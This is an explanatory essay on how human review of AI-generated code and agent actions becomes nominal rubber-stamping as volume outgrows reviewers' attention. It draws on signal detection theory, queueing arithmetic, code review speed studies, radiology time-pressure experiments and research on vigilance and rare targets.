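# How human review turns into rubber-stamping when volume outgrows attention

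## What a review does, and how to tell that it has become nominal

Human review is the examination of a piece of work by a person who can refuse it before it takes effect. Judges review warrant applications this way, and engineers review each other's code. Increasingly, the work comes from AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk ones. But each reviewer has limited attention. If the number of items keeps growing, a reviewer can keep pace by approving them without examining them, which most people call rubber-stamping. The reviewer then still approves work on schedule but stops very little of it.

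*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a goal of using AI tools to double the number of pull requests they merge. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which a colleague reviews before it goes in.) By April 2026, output per head had nearly doubled, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests. An engineer who used to find five requests waiting in the morning would now find ten. The added ones tend to be larger, and she would still have her own code to write. She would have to work longer hours, let the queue grow, or spend less time on each request. Across the company, a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment.

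### The steps of a review

To review a request properly, the engineer opens it, works out what the change does, compares that with a standard such as the specification or the security rules, and decides whether to approve it. If she refuses, her refusal must actually stop the change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Nearly all the time goes into understanding the change and comparing it with the standard, but these two steps usually leave no entry in a log, so a hurried reviewer can skip them and the record will look the same.

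A step in the review can also fail when the reviewer is willing to do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves the general plan of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser) cannot catch a wrong value in a single command. Understanding the agent's actions may also be too demanding for the reviewer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that the approver has to keep in mind the agent's goals, current state and past actions, while judging each new action as an expert in the task would.

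*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether a reviewer's refusal works. The test follows one action from approval to its lasting effect and checks whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a modified action needs a fresh approval. Without these properties, the approval step may only record that somebody clicked before the action, even though the click could not change it. The author tried the test on their own approval queue, and the queue failed.

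### When an approval is nominal

An approval is nominal if the reviewer would have given it whatever the item contained. The test is whether the same reviewer, with the same queue and at the same hour of the day, would have decided differently if the item had been faulty.

This is easy to confuse with a different counterfactual. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to yield any decision. If nothing merges until the engineer clicks "approve", she meets that definition even when she approves everything unread and her click doesn't depend on what the item contains. Baum and Laux accept that someone who must click "approve" each time, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything.

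A reviewer's decision may also depend on only one feature of the item. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays accounts, from Human Rights Watch among others, of officers who spent as little as twenty seconds checking the output of AI targeting systems before approving it, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. On those accounts, an officer would have stopped an item with the wrong characteristic, but the approval was nominal for every other kind of error.

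Nobody can run the test on a single approval, because the reviewer saw only one version of the item. A careful engineer and a careless one who approve the same sound change leave identical records. The difference between them appears over many items, when some of those items are faulty.

### Sensitivity and criterion

For a stream of items, prevalence is the share that are faulty. The catch rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer stops. Signal detection theory, a body of work on how observers pick out signals from noise, turns H and F into two further numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them in their standard form:

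d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33.

Each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty items mostly give more than sound ones, so the amounts form two overlapping humps when plotted, one for each kind of item. The reviewer stops an item when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones. It is the distance between the centers of the humps in units of their spread, which this form of the theory assumes is the same for both. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. A reviewer with a high positive c requires a lot of evidence before calling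 an item faulty.

The distinction is easier to see when researchers move the threshold after the judgments have been made. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, on a scale from −3 (absolutely certain that they do not) to 3 (absolutely certain that they do). The researchers then calculated d′ and c at six different cutoffs on the scale, changing how much certainty counted as a "yes" without changing the judgments themselves.

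A reviewer with a high c can be right to approve nearly everything. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common the signals are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 2% of items are faulty and a missed fault does as much harm as a needless stop. The reviewer then does best to stop an item only if a faulty item is at least 49 times as likely as a sound one to produce the evidence. If a missed fault does 49 times as much harm as a needless stop, the required ratio drops to one.

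In the theory's terms, approval is fully nominal when d′ is zero. H then equals F, so the reviewer stops faulty and sound items at the same rate, and the threshold affects how many items get through but not which ones.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 20 are faulty. The table compares four reviewers. The suspicious reviewer's catch and false-alarm rates come from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, which uses them to explain its terms.

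| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Items approved | Faults missed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 97.2% | 2 | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| Perfunctory | 10% | 1% | 98.8% | 18 | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| Stops items at random | 2.8% | 2.8% | 97.2% | about 19 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Suspicious | 99% | 58% | 41.2% | 0 or 1 | 2.12 | −1.26 |

The careful reviewer stops 18 faulty items and the perfunctory reviewer stops 2, while each also stops about 10 sound ones. The perfunctory reviewer lets through nine times as many faults, but the two approval rates differ by 1.6 percentage points.

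This follows from how rare the faults are. At a prevalence of 2%, catching every fault instead of none lowers the approval rate by only two points, and a reviewer who becomes slightly stricter about sound items can lower it just as much. A supervisor who sees an approval rate of 97.2% could be looking at the careful reviewer or at someone who stops 28 items in a thousand at random. A low approval rate is no better as evidence of good review. The suspicious reviewer misses almost nothing but stops more than half of the sound work, which few organizations could tolerate for long. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about official oversight: a high rate of corrections does not amount to good oversight, and auditors should read individual cases alongside the numbers.

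The false-alarm rate also helps show why the perfunctory reviewer misses so many flawed items. If the careful reviewer kept the same sensitivity but became more reluctant to object, until the catch rate fell to 10%, the false-alarm rate would drop below one in a million. The perfunctory reviewer still stops 1% of sound items, so the problem is a reduced ability to tell sound items from flawed ones.

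### What does separate the two reviewers

An ordinary approval log does not mark which items were faulty, since there would be little need for the review if anyone knew that beforehand. Organizations therefore fall back on indirect measures or paperwork. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may presume that oversight works, with tests on real reviewers, which can show whether it works but are expensive and may apply to only one setting.

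**Seeded faults** are known faults that a tester places in the stream to see whether the reviewer stops them. With 20 seeds, the careful reviewer stops about 18 and the perfunctory one about 2, so a small test is enough to tell them apart. Finer comparisons need more seeds, because 18 stops out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between roughly 70% and 97%. Seeds also cover only the kinds of fault the tester thought of, and reviewers who recognize them, or hear about the test, will look better than they are. A generally suspicious reviewer catches seeds by accident, so *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether a rejection names the criterion the item violated.

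The function z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so d′ can't be calculated for a reviewer who stops nothing. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies, adds 0.5 to each count of stops and 1 to each total of items. But with 20 faulty and 980 sound items, this correction gives a reviewer who approved all 1,000 a d′ of about 1.3, higher than the perfunctory reviewer's score of about 1.1 by the same method. Using equal numbers of faulty and sound items in the test avoids this problem.

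*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether tests of reviewer complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. Researchers have nonetheless planted commands among the approval requests that AI agents send their users, and doing this regularly may itself help keep reviewers attentive.

**Time per item** works best as a lower bound, because nobody reads a thousand changed lines in twenty seconds. Above that bound, it is poor evidence of how careful a review was, because experts are quick and distracted people are slow. The measure also depends on when the clock starts. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public repositories. The median time from the opening of a request to its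 review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The likelier explanation is that requests waited longer in the queue. The reviewers had probably not become more thorough, since they approved more often and wrote 22% fewer comments per review as they gained experience.

A comment about a specific line is decent evidence that somebody read that line. A lack of comments is ambiguous, because sound work may not need any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' repositories and found that about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use still received a formal review from another person, as in early 2024, but the rate of comments on them had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level. It is hard to tell from the outside which figure describes the state of review, though the drop in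 comments is more worrying.

The wording of comments seems to be a weaker signal than their number. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reused the same dataset of 400 reviewers, so their result is not independent evidence. They applied four measures of how varied, specific and constructive the comments were, and none declined significantly as approvals rose. Where they did find a link over time, approvals changed before technical detail did, so the change in detail came too late to be an early warning. Automated comments further distort the count, since review bots accounted for about half of all comment events at the company that He and colleagues studied.

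**Later reversals.** If an organization undoes approved work more often, review has presumably missed something. A steady rate of reversals is weaker evidence that review still works. He et al. found that reverts and later fixes stayed flat while the load per reviewer doubled. Perhaps the lighter reviews caught as much as before. But the number of missed faults depends on how many items are faulty as well as on the share of faults caught. If only about 2 items in 1,000 were faulty instead of 20, the perfunctory reviewer would miss 2 faults, as many as the careful one missed among 20, and nobody would see a change until the quality of the work slipped. A reversal also requires that someone notices the fault, which may take months or never happen.

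Organizations can look for missed faults instead of waiting for them to surface. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a second person re-examine a sample of the items that the first reviewer approved. When faults are rare, the sample has to be large. In 100 items that the perfunctory reviewer approved, an auditor who misses nothing would find about 2 faulty ones on average, and would have a 16% chance of finding none.

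**Decisions that vary with content.** The test closest to the definition of nominal approval is whether a reviewer's decisions differ when items differ in ways that ought to matter. The crudest version, looking for people who approve everything, finds few of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, only five of the 400 reviewers approved every time. Variation alone proves little, however, because a reviewer may stop items at random or respond to the author's name or the length of the change. Stated reasons for rejection help to distinguish these cases, but careful approvals often come without any reasons.

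A change in reviewers' decisions over time is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and they concede that if the code improved, the rise in approvals was a rational response. If a bank claims that a person approves its agent's actions, Hsu and colleagues would treat that claim as failed if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. But they say it is still an open research question which patterns in a log show that someone looked carefully.

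## What happens to the time spent on each item when volume grows

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many items arrive and how long a proper review of each one takes. Utilization combines these in one number:

utilization = (items per day × minutes for a proper review) ÷ reviewers' available minutes per day

Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day for reviewing, or 1,800 minutes in total, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. At 90 items a day, utilization is 1 and the reviewers have no time to spare. Utilization rises to 2 at 180 items and 4 at 360.

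If utilization is above 1 and items keep arriving at the same pace, at least one of four things must happen. The queue can grow. At 180 items a day, reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each fall 90 items further behind every day, so after ten working days 900 items are waiting. Some items can go through unreviewed. The organization can add reviewers or hours, which have the same effect on the formula. Or reviewers can spend less time on each item.

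The pressure starts before utilization (u) reaches 1, because items arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average number of items waiting or under review is u/(1 − u). That is 4 items at 80% utilization, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

Shortening reviews is the easiest response to growing volume because it can happen without anyone deciding to do it. Hiring reviewers requires someone to approve the budget, and people complain about a long queue, but few people notice a shorter review. An organization can set the review time for each item in advance, as patent offices do for their examiners, though that time may also be too short.

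Shorter reviews also make utilization easy to miscalculate. Utilization calculated from the logged minutes per item will hardly ever exceed 1, because reviewers with twice as many items spend half as long on each. At the company where the load per reviewer doubled, He and colleagues concluded that demand for review had exceeded capacity, but a figure based on logged minutes could have stayed flat. The time a proper review takes has to be measured another way, such as in a trial where reviewers have no queue.

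### Why set-up time matters so much

Halving the time for a review doesn't necessarily halve the catch rate. Suppose that a review of t minutes has the catch rate

H(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

This curve describes a reviewer who has the same chance, just under 10%, of noticing a previously unnoticed fault in each minute. Each minute of review therefore adds less to the catch rate than the one before. The catch rate is 86% at 20 minutes, 63% at 10 and 39% at 5.

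Now suppose the reviewer needs the first five minutes to understand what the item is for, what it touches and what the rules are, and can't recognize a fault until then. The catch rate becomes 1 − e^(−(t−5)/10) for reviews longer than five minutes and zero for shorter ones. The table applies the original and delayed curves to the five reviewers, with one item in ten faulty.

| Items per day | Minutes each | Faulty items | Catch rate, no set-up | Faults caught | Catch rate, 5-minute set-up | Faults caught |
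|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 9 | 86% | 7.8 | 78% | 7.0 |
| 180 | 10 | 18 | 63% | 11.4 | 39% | 7.1 |
| 360 | 5 | 36 | 39% | 14.2 | 0% | 0 |

Without set-up time, thin review is weak but still worth having. Reviewers catch nearly twice as many faults at 360 items a day as at 90, so a manager who counts only catches would think review had improved. But the number of faults they miss rises from about 1 a day to about 22. With these numbers, they can never catch more than 18 faults a day, however many items arrive, while the number they miss has no upper limit.

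With set-up time included, the total barely changes when the volume first doubles, then collapses when it doubles again. Set-up takes 450 of the 1,800 minutes at 90 items, 900 at 180, and all 1,800 at 360. At 360 items, five people spend full days opening every item and honestly trying to understand it, but all their approvals are nominal because they have no time left to judge what they have read.

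Set-up time also changes how the reviewers should divide their time among 360 items. If they gave 90 items the full 20 minutes each and let the other 270 through unread, they would catch 7 faults, whereas splitting the time evenly across all 360 would catch none. The most they could catch by picking items at random is about 7.6, by reviewing 133 items for 13 to 14 minutes each. Without set-up time, they should review every item briefly, which would catch 14 faults, compared with 8 from a full review of a quarter of them.

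The curve is an illustration, not a measured law. The 10 and the 5 keep the arithmetic simple, and the table ignores false alarms. A real stream also mixes kinds of fault. Within seconds, a reviewer can spot a password left in the code, but they need to know the system to tell that a change breaks an assumption elsewhere in it. So a catch rate of zero is too low as an average, though it may be about right for faults that depend on context. A hurried reviewer could still catch and comment on the obvious faults, and the review would look healthy.

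Set-up time is harder to estimate in practice. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues studied reviewers at the telecommunications company Lucent in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*. They found that a document's size had only a limited influence on how much effort reviewers put into preparing, and that this effort affected the number of defects they detected more than size did. If small documents need nearly as much preparation as large ones, part of that effort is presumably fixed. But preparation here includes looking for defects as well as getting oriented, so the result doesn't isolate set-up. Set-up time must also vary a lot with the order of the work, since a reviewer who handles five items from the same project in a row only has to learn the project once.

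### Inspection speed in software

Software engineers have long measured review speed in lines of code per hour and compared it with the share of defects reviewers find. A common recommendation is to read no more than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, reviewing five 200-line requests takes five hours, which just about fits into a working day, but reviewing ten takes ten hours, which does not.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested the recommended limit of 200 lines an hour on two sets of programs (371 and 246) from the Personal Software Process, a training course. Programmers on the course review their own work before compiling it and record their time and defects. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects found, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for programmer ability. Reviews at or below that rate found more than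 half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

An earlier analysis of data from the same course shows the size of the difference more clearly. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, reports that for C programs, code reviews faster than 200 lines an hour removed about 42% of the defects present, against 52% for slower ones. The gap for C++ was about the same. These percentages count only defects that somebody eventually found, so the true catch rates are lower. Speed explained only about 2% of the variation between reviews, many of which found either every defect or none. Paulk found no speed at which performance clearly changed, so 200 lines an hour is a reasonable guide but not a threshold.

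This decline is gentle, more like the curve without set-up time. That may be because the programmers were reviewing code they had just written and already knew what it was supposed to do. A colleague seeing the code for the first time would have to work that out, so the results from the course probably understate how much hurrying would harm a colleague's review.

Paulk found an exception in another dataset, which covered 162 team inspections on a project that had maintained a high-reliability system for years. The recommended limit was 250 lines an hour. The faster inspections found 72% of the defects and the slower ones 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a lapse in one did little damage. The inspectors may also have known the system well enough to tell which code they could read quickly.

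The best-known figures come from Smart Bear, a company that sold a code review tool and studied its use by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months in 2005 and 2006. Its summary, published on AgileConnection as *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear concluded that reviewers should go no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code. At 400 lines an hour, reading all 3.2 million lines once would take 8,000 hours, or 160 hours for each of the 50 developers.

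The evidence for these limits is weaker than the sample size suggests. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the full chapter, the developer Conley notes that Smart Bear didn't fully trust the defect records in its own database and counted defects by hand in 300 of the reviews. Of those 300 reviews, 61% had found no defects. Among reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer defects per thousand lines than average.

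But defects per thousand lines doesn't show what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many there were. A reviewer may speed through a long list of renamed variables because it contains little that could be wrong. The measure also falls automatically as speed rises. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour at any speed will find 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour, and 15 per thousand at 1,000. Smart Bear described the number of defects found per hour as constant. If that were right, hurried reviewers at Cisco found as many defects in a day as careful ones and missed more, as the curve without set-up time predicts for very short reviews. The evidence for a constant rate is thin, though. Reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews, but the rate could still have varied widely below 20.

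Smart Bear nonetheless advises spending at least five minutes on any review, even of a single line, as a rule of thumb about set-up time. Cisco developers could reduce that time by annotating their code to explain the changes, as they did in about 15% of reviews. Reviewers of annotated code found hardly any defects. Smart Bear read through 300 of these reviews and concluded that the developers had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, since reviewers still argued with the notes and raised points about other code. Conley thinks it more likely that a guided reviewer stops questioning. Smart Bear didn't report how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

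### Making the same people hurry

Experts work quickly and difficult items take longer, so comparing fast reviews with slow ones can make speed look harmless when it isn't. A better test is to have the same people review comparable items at two speeds.

*Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015) reports a pilot experiment with five radiologists. The researchers selected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, graded them by difficulty and measured each radiologist's normal reading time. Each radiologist then read 12 randomly assigned scans at normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. There were 6 major misses in the 60 readings at normal speed (10%) and 16 in the 60 fast readings (about 27%; p = 0.032). Four of the five radiologists had more major misses at the faster speed. Because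 a radiologist at double speed also reads twice as many scans, the number of major misses per hour rises more than fivefold.

This is good evidence that hurrying causes misses, but it doesn't pin down how many. If all the readings are treated as independent, the data fit an increase of about 3 to 30 percentage points. The figures are misses per scan, not per abnormality, so they don't give a catch rate to compare with the curve. Twelve scans also can't show how radiologists adapt or tire over months at that pace. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to the normal workload. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, in Radiology Business, summarizes a critique by Muroff and Berlin, who object to any generalization from this literature because so many of the studies used only a few radiologists and a limited number of images.

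Hurrying may not reduce accuracy much when the images are simple. Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, randomly assigned 21 final-year radiography students to look at 30 X-rays for 15 seconds each, for 30 seconds each, or for as long as they liked. Accuracy was 83%, 78% and 75% respectively. The 15-second group raised about half as many false alarms as either other group, perhaps because students with more time persuaded themselves they saw things that weren't there. With seven students per group, none of the differences was significant. Whitaker and Cox also relay an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which 14 radiologists read batches of images at three speeds. Again, false alarms fell under time pressure, and nearly all the radiologists coped with half their usual time, but they said they couldn't keep it up.

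AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study by Lazic that found no effect of time. Reports with errors took nearly as long on average as reports without them, with CT scans averaging 25.8 and 25.0 minutes respectively. This is weak evidence that speed is harmless. The sample had only 27 CT scans, and individual times varied so much (the standard deviation was about 16 minutes) that a real difference of several minutes could easily go unnoticed. Hard scans also take longer and produce more errors, which would hide any harm from rushing the easy ones.

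Other researchers have measured workload by shift. *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* (Yee, 2022) reports a study by Ivanovic and colleagues in which radiologists made more errors reading brain and spine images on high-volume shifts. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where emergency radiologists produced about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and a smaller share of the night reports needed correction. The difference in correction rates wasn't significant, and the hospital requires a day of rest before each night shift, so the lighter load may not be the reason.

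The largest of these data sets separates reading pace from the number of scans already read that day. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) analyzed 5,191 CT scans of the colon that seven radiologists read at two hospitals. Radiologists who spent longer on normal scans than their colleagues also found more polyps, though with only seven radiologists this is a loose association. Obaro and colleagues propose a minimum of 20 minutes per scan. They estimated reading times from the gaps between finished reports and excluded gaps under five minutes as a sign of batch sign-off, so the timings omit any scans that radiologists actually read that quickly.

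A scan's place in the day's reading order had a clearer effect. Radiologists found a polyp or cancer that a later procedure confirmed in 12.3% of the scans they read first in the day and 7.6% of those they read fifth or later. About 90% of the findings that doctors followed up proved correct, whether the scan was read early or late. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant to report a finding, that share should have risen, so their sensitivity probably fell. Urgent cases may have gone to the front of the queue, but both hospitals normally read scans in date order. At one hospital, the average time per scan fell from about 20 minutes to 16 over the day, which could account for some of the decline in detection. At the other, the detection rate fell even though radiologists spent as long on late scans as on early ones.

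## How detection falls over long watches and when faults are rare

At one of the two hospitals in the colon-scan study, radiologists found less late in the day even though they spent as long on each scan as they had earlier. So enough time per item doesn't guarantee a steady catch rate. Psychologists have studied two other ways in which detection falls. In the vigilance decrement, people watching for an occasional signal detect fewer of them the longer they watch, so a break should help. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a target more often when few items contain one, which can affect even a well-rested reviewer on the first item of the morning.

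### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators became worse at spotting submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and at spotting aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. For two hours, air force observers watched a pointer move around a clock-like face in small steps, about one a second. Roughly 12 times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the observer had to report it. Performance dropped by roughly 10 to 15% after the first half hour. Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*).

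Only about 0.7% of the pointer's steps were double jumps, so the observers were also looking for something rare. But the jumps were as rare in the first half hour as in the last, so rarity alone can't explain why performance got worse.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Later researchers found that lost sleep and alcohol speed up the decline. In a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, See and colleagues compared sensitivity at the start and end of each watch and found an average loss of roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

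A faster stream of events can make detection fall much more steeply over a watch, but only in some tasks. When people had to compare a sight or sound with a standard they remembered, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to one standard deviation at the fastest. When everything they had to compare was in front of them and the judgment involved only brightness, loudness or a similar quality, a faster stream made the loss slightly smaller.

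In an experiment by Parasuraman, listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each burst contained everything they needed to decide. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Over 45 minutes, detections and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity fell only among people who compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

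### Why attention fails

Overload theories attribute the decline to the effort of watching, which exhausts limited mental resources that people can't easily replenish during the task, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review. More demanding tasks do tend to produce a larger decline. In experiments described in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026), people did worse over time when they had to hold both spatial and verbal information in mind than when they had to hold only one kind.

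Underload theories instead hold that watching a pointer is dull, so people respond automatically or begin to think about something else. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites supporting evidence that people who report acting mindlessly also perform worse when targets are infrequent. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions, which blamed falling arousal, had trouble explaining why people find these tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions based on mindlessness and mind-wandering handle that objection better.

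A further explanation is that attending to the pointer keeps people from attending to anything else, and the alternatives become more appealing the longer the pointer does nothing interesting. On this account, people haven't exhausted their attention and could recover immediately if they had a reason to. That fits the telephone call, which restored performance without giving anyone much rest. It fits less well with the failure of Mackworth's appeals to pay attention, though the appeals may have given the observers too little reason. An engineer reviewing code could turn to her own unfinished work instead, which is no less tempting when the review queue is longer.

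Detection may also fall during a watch because people's expectations change. Someone new to a watch may overestimate how many signals are coming and report too many, then cut back until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this as a major contributor to the vigilance decrement. If this is right, the decrement comes partly from people learning how rare signals are, and the drop in detection over long watches shares a cause with the drop when faults are rare.

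Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain the decline, and the evidence does seem too mixed for that. The theories matter for review because they suggest different remedies. A break should restore depleted mental resources but would do little for a reviewer who has learned to expect no faults. Feedback has a good record. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that it helps, though how much depends on the person's cognitive ability.

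### Seeing less or reporting less

Fewer detections could result from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. Researchers have disagreed about this since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion moved, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that sensitivity fell. In 1977, Swets reported that a stricter criterion nearly always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. In 1995, a meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in a wide range of tasks.

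Many of those losses may be artifacts. *Beyond detection rate* explains that a stricter criterion should reduce false alarms as well as detections, but observers in classic vigilance tasks make so few false alarms that the number can barely fall. Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 5 throughout the watch but becomes stricter, and detections drop from 90% in the first half to 75% in the second. With 1,000 non-signals in each half, the observer will probably make no false alarms in either. The usual correction for zero counts then gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% for both halves, and the measured d′ falls from about 4.6 to 4.0 although sensitivity has not changed.

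Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by having people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged creatures. In one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers compared targets with all the other words, but only the criterion changed when they compared targets with just the similar words. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but think it goes too far to conclude that real losses never occur.

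A third possibility, which matters more for rubber-stamping, is that the observer was not looking. In signal detection terms, this can easily be mistaken for lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. The careful reviewer from the first section stops 90% of faulty items and 1% of sound ones, for a d′ of 3.61. If she approves half of her items without reading them and reviews the rest as well as before, she stops 45% and 0.5%. Her d′ then appears to fall to about 2.4 and her criterion appears to rise from 0.52 to 1.35, although neither has changed for the items she reads.

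Recent analyses give these lapses a larger role. Klein and Feltmate describe a method that detects lapses by fitting a curve to people's responses across signals of different strengths, since someone who isn't looking will miss even the strongest signals. The first study to use it found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Other researchers applied it to a large existing dataset that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, and found evidence of lapses instead. This suggests checking whether a reviewer misses glaring faults, which probably means they have stopped reading. A reviewer who misses only subtle faults may need better tools or more time.

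### When targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target such as a tool, much as an airport screener searches an X-ray of a bag. In most earlier laboratory searches, a target was present about half the time. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

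The best summary of later work is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of around 50% and a lower one, most often 2% to 5%. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The average change in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. The direction of the criterion shift is hard to doubt, but its size is probably an overestimate, since the smaller studies reported the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

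Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that radiologists and US airport screeners have shown this effect, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. The readers in the clinic missed a much higher share of the same cancers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, citing this study, reports that radiologists miss up to 30% of cancers.

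In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers suggest that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from 50 cancers at one hospital. The clinic and the test session also differed in more than prevalence. Calling a patient back from the clinic causes her worry and further tests, while a false alarm in a test session harms nobody, so the radiologists had another reason to report cancer more readily in the session.

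### Why the criterion moves and the search ends early

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose a searcher has a d′ of 3 and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. When half of the items have targets, the searcher makes the fewest errors by missing 7% of the targets, as people in the 2005 experiment did. At 1% prevalence, the searcher makes the fewest errors by missing 51%. By that standard, the actual miss rate of 30% would mean that people adjusted too little. But a missed bomb is far worse than a needless bag search, and people don't seem to give that difference enough weight. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared the effects of reward and prevalence and found that prevalence had more effect on how people searched, although a larger reward for the rare targets did help.

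People can learn this from feedback without calculating it. If someone learns after every item whether they were right, they mostly learn that another "nothing there" was correct. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in studies that gave feedback after every item than in those that gave none. In some tasks without feedback, such as spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. The effect can even reverse when people sort items into categories. As one category becomes rare, they start counting milder cases as members of it.

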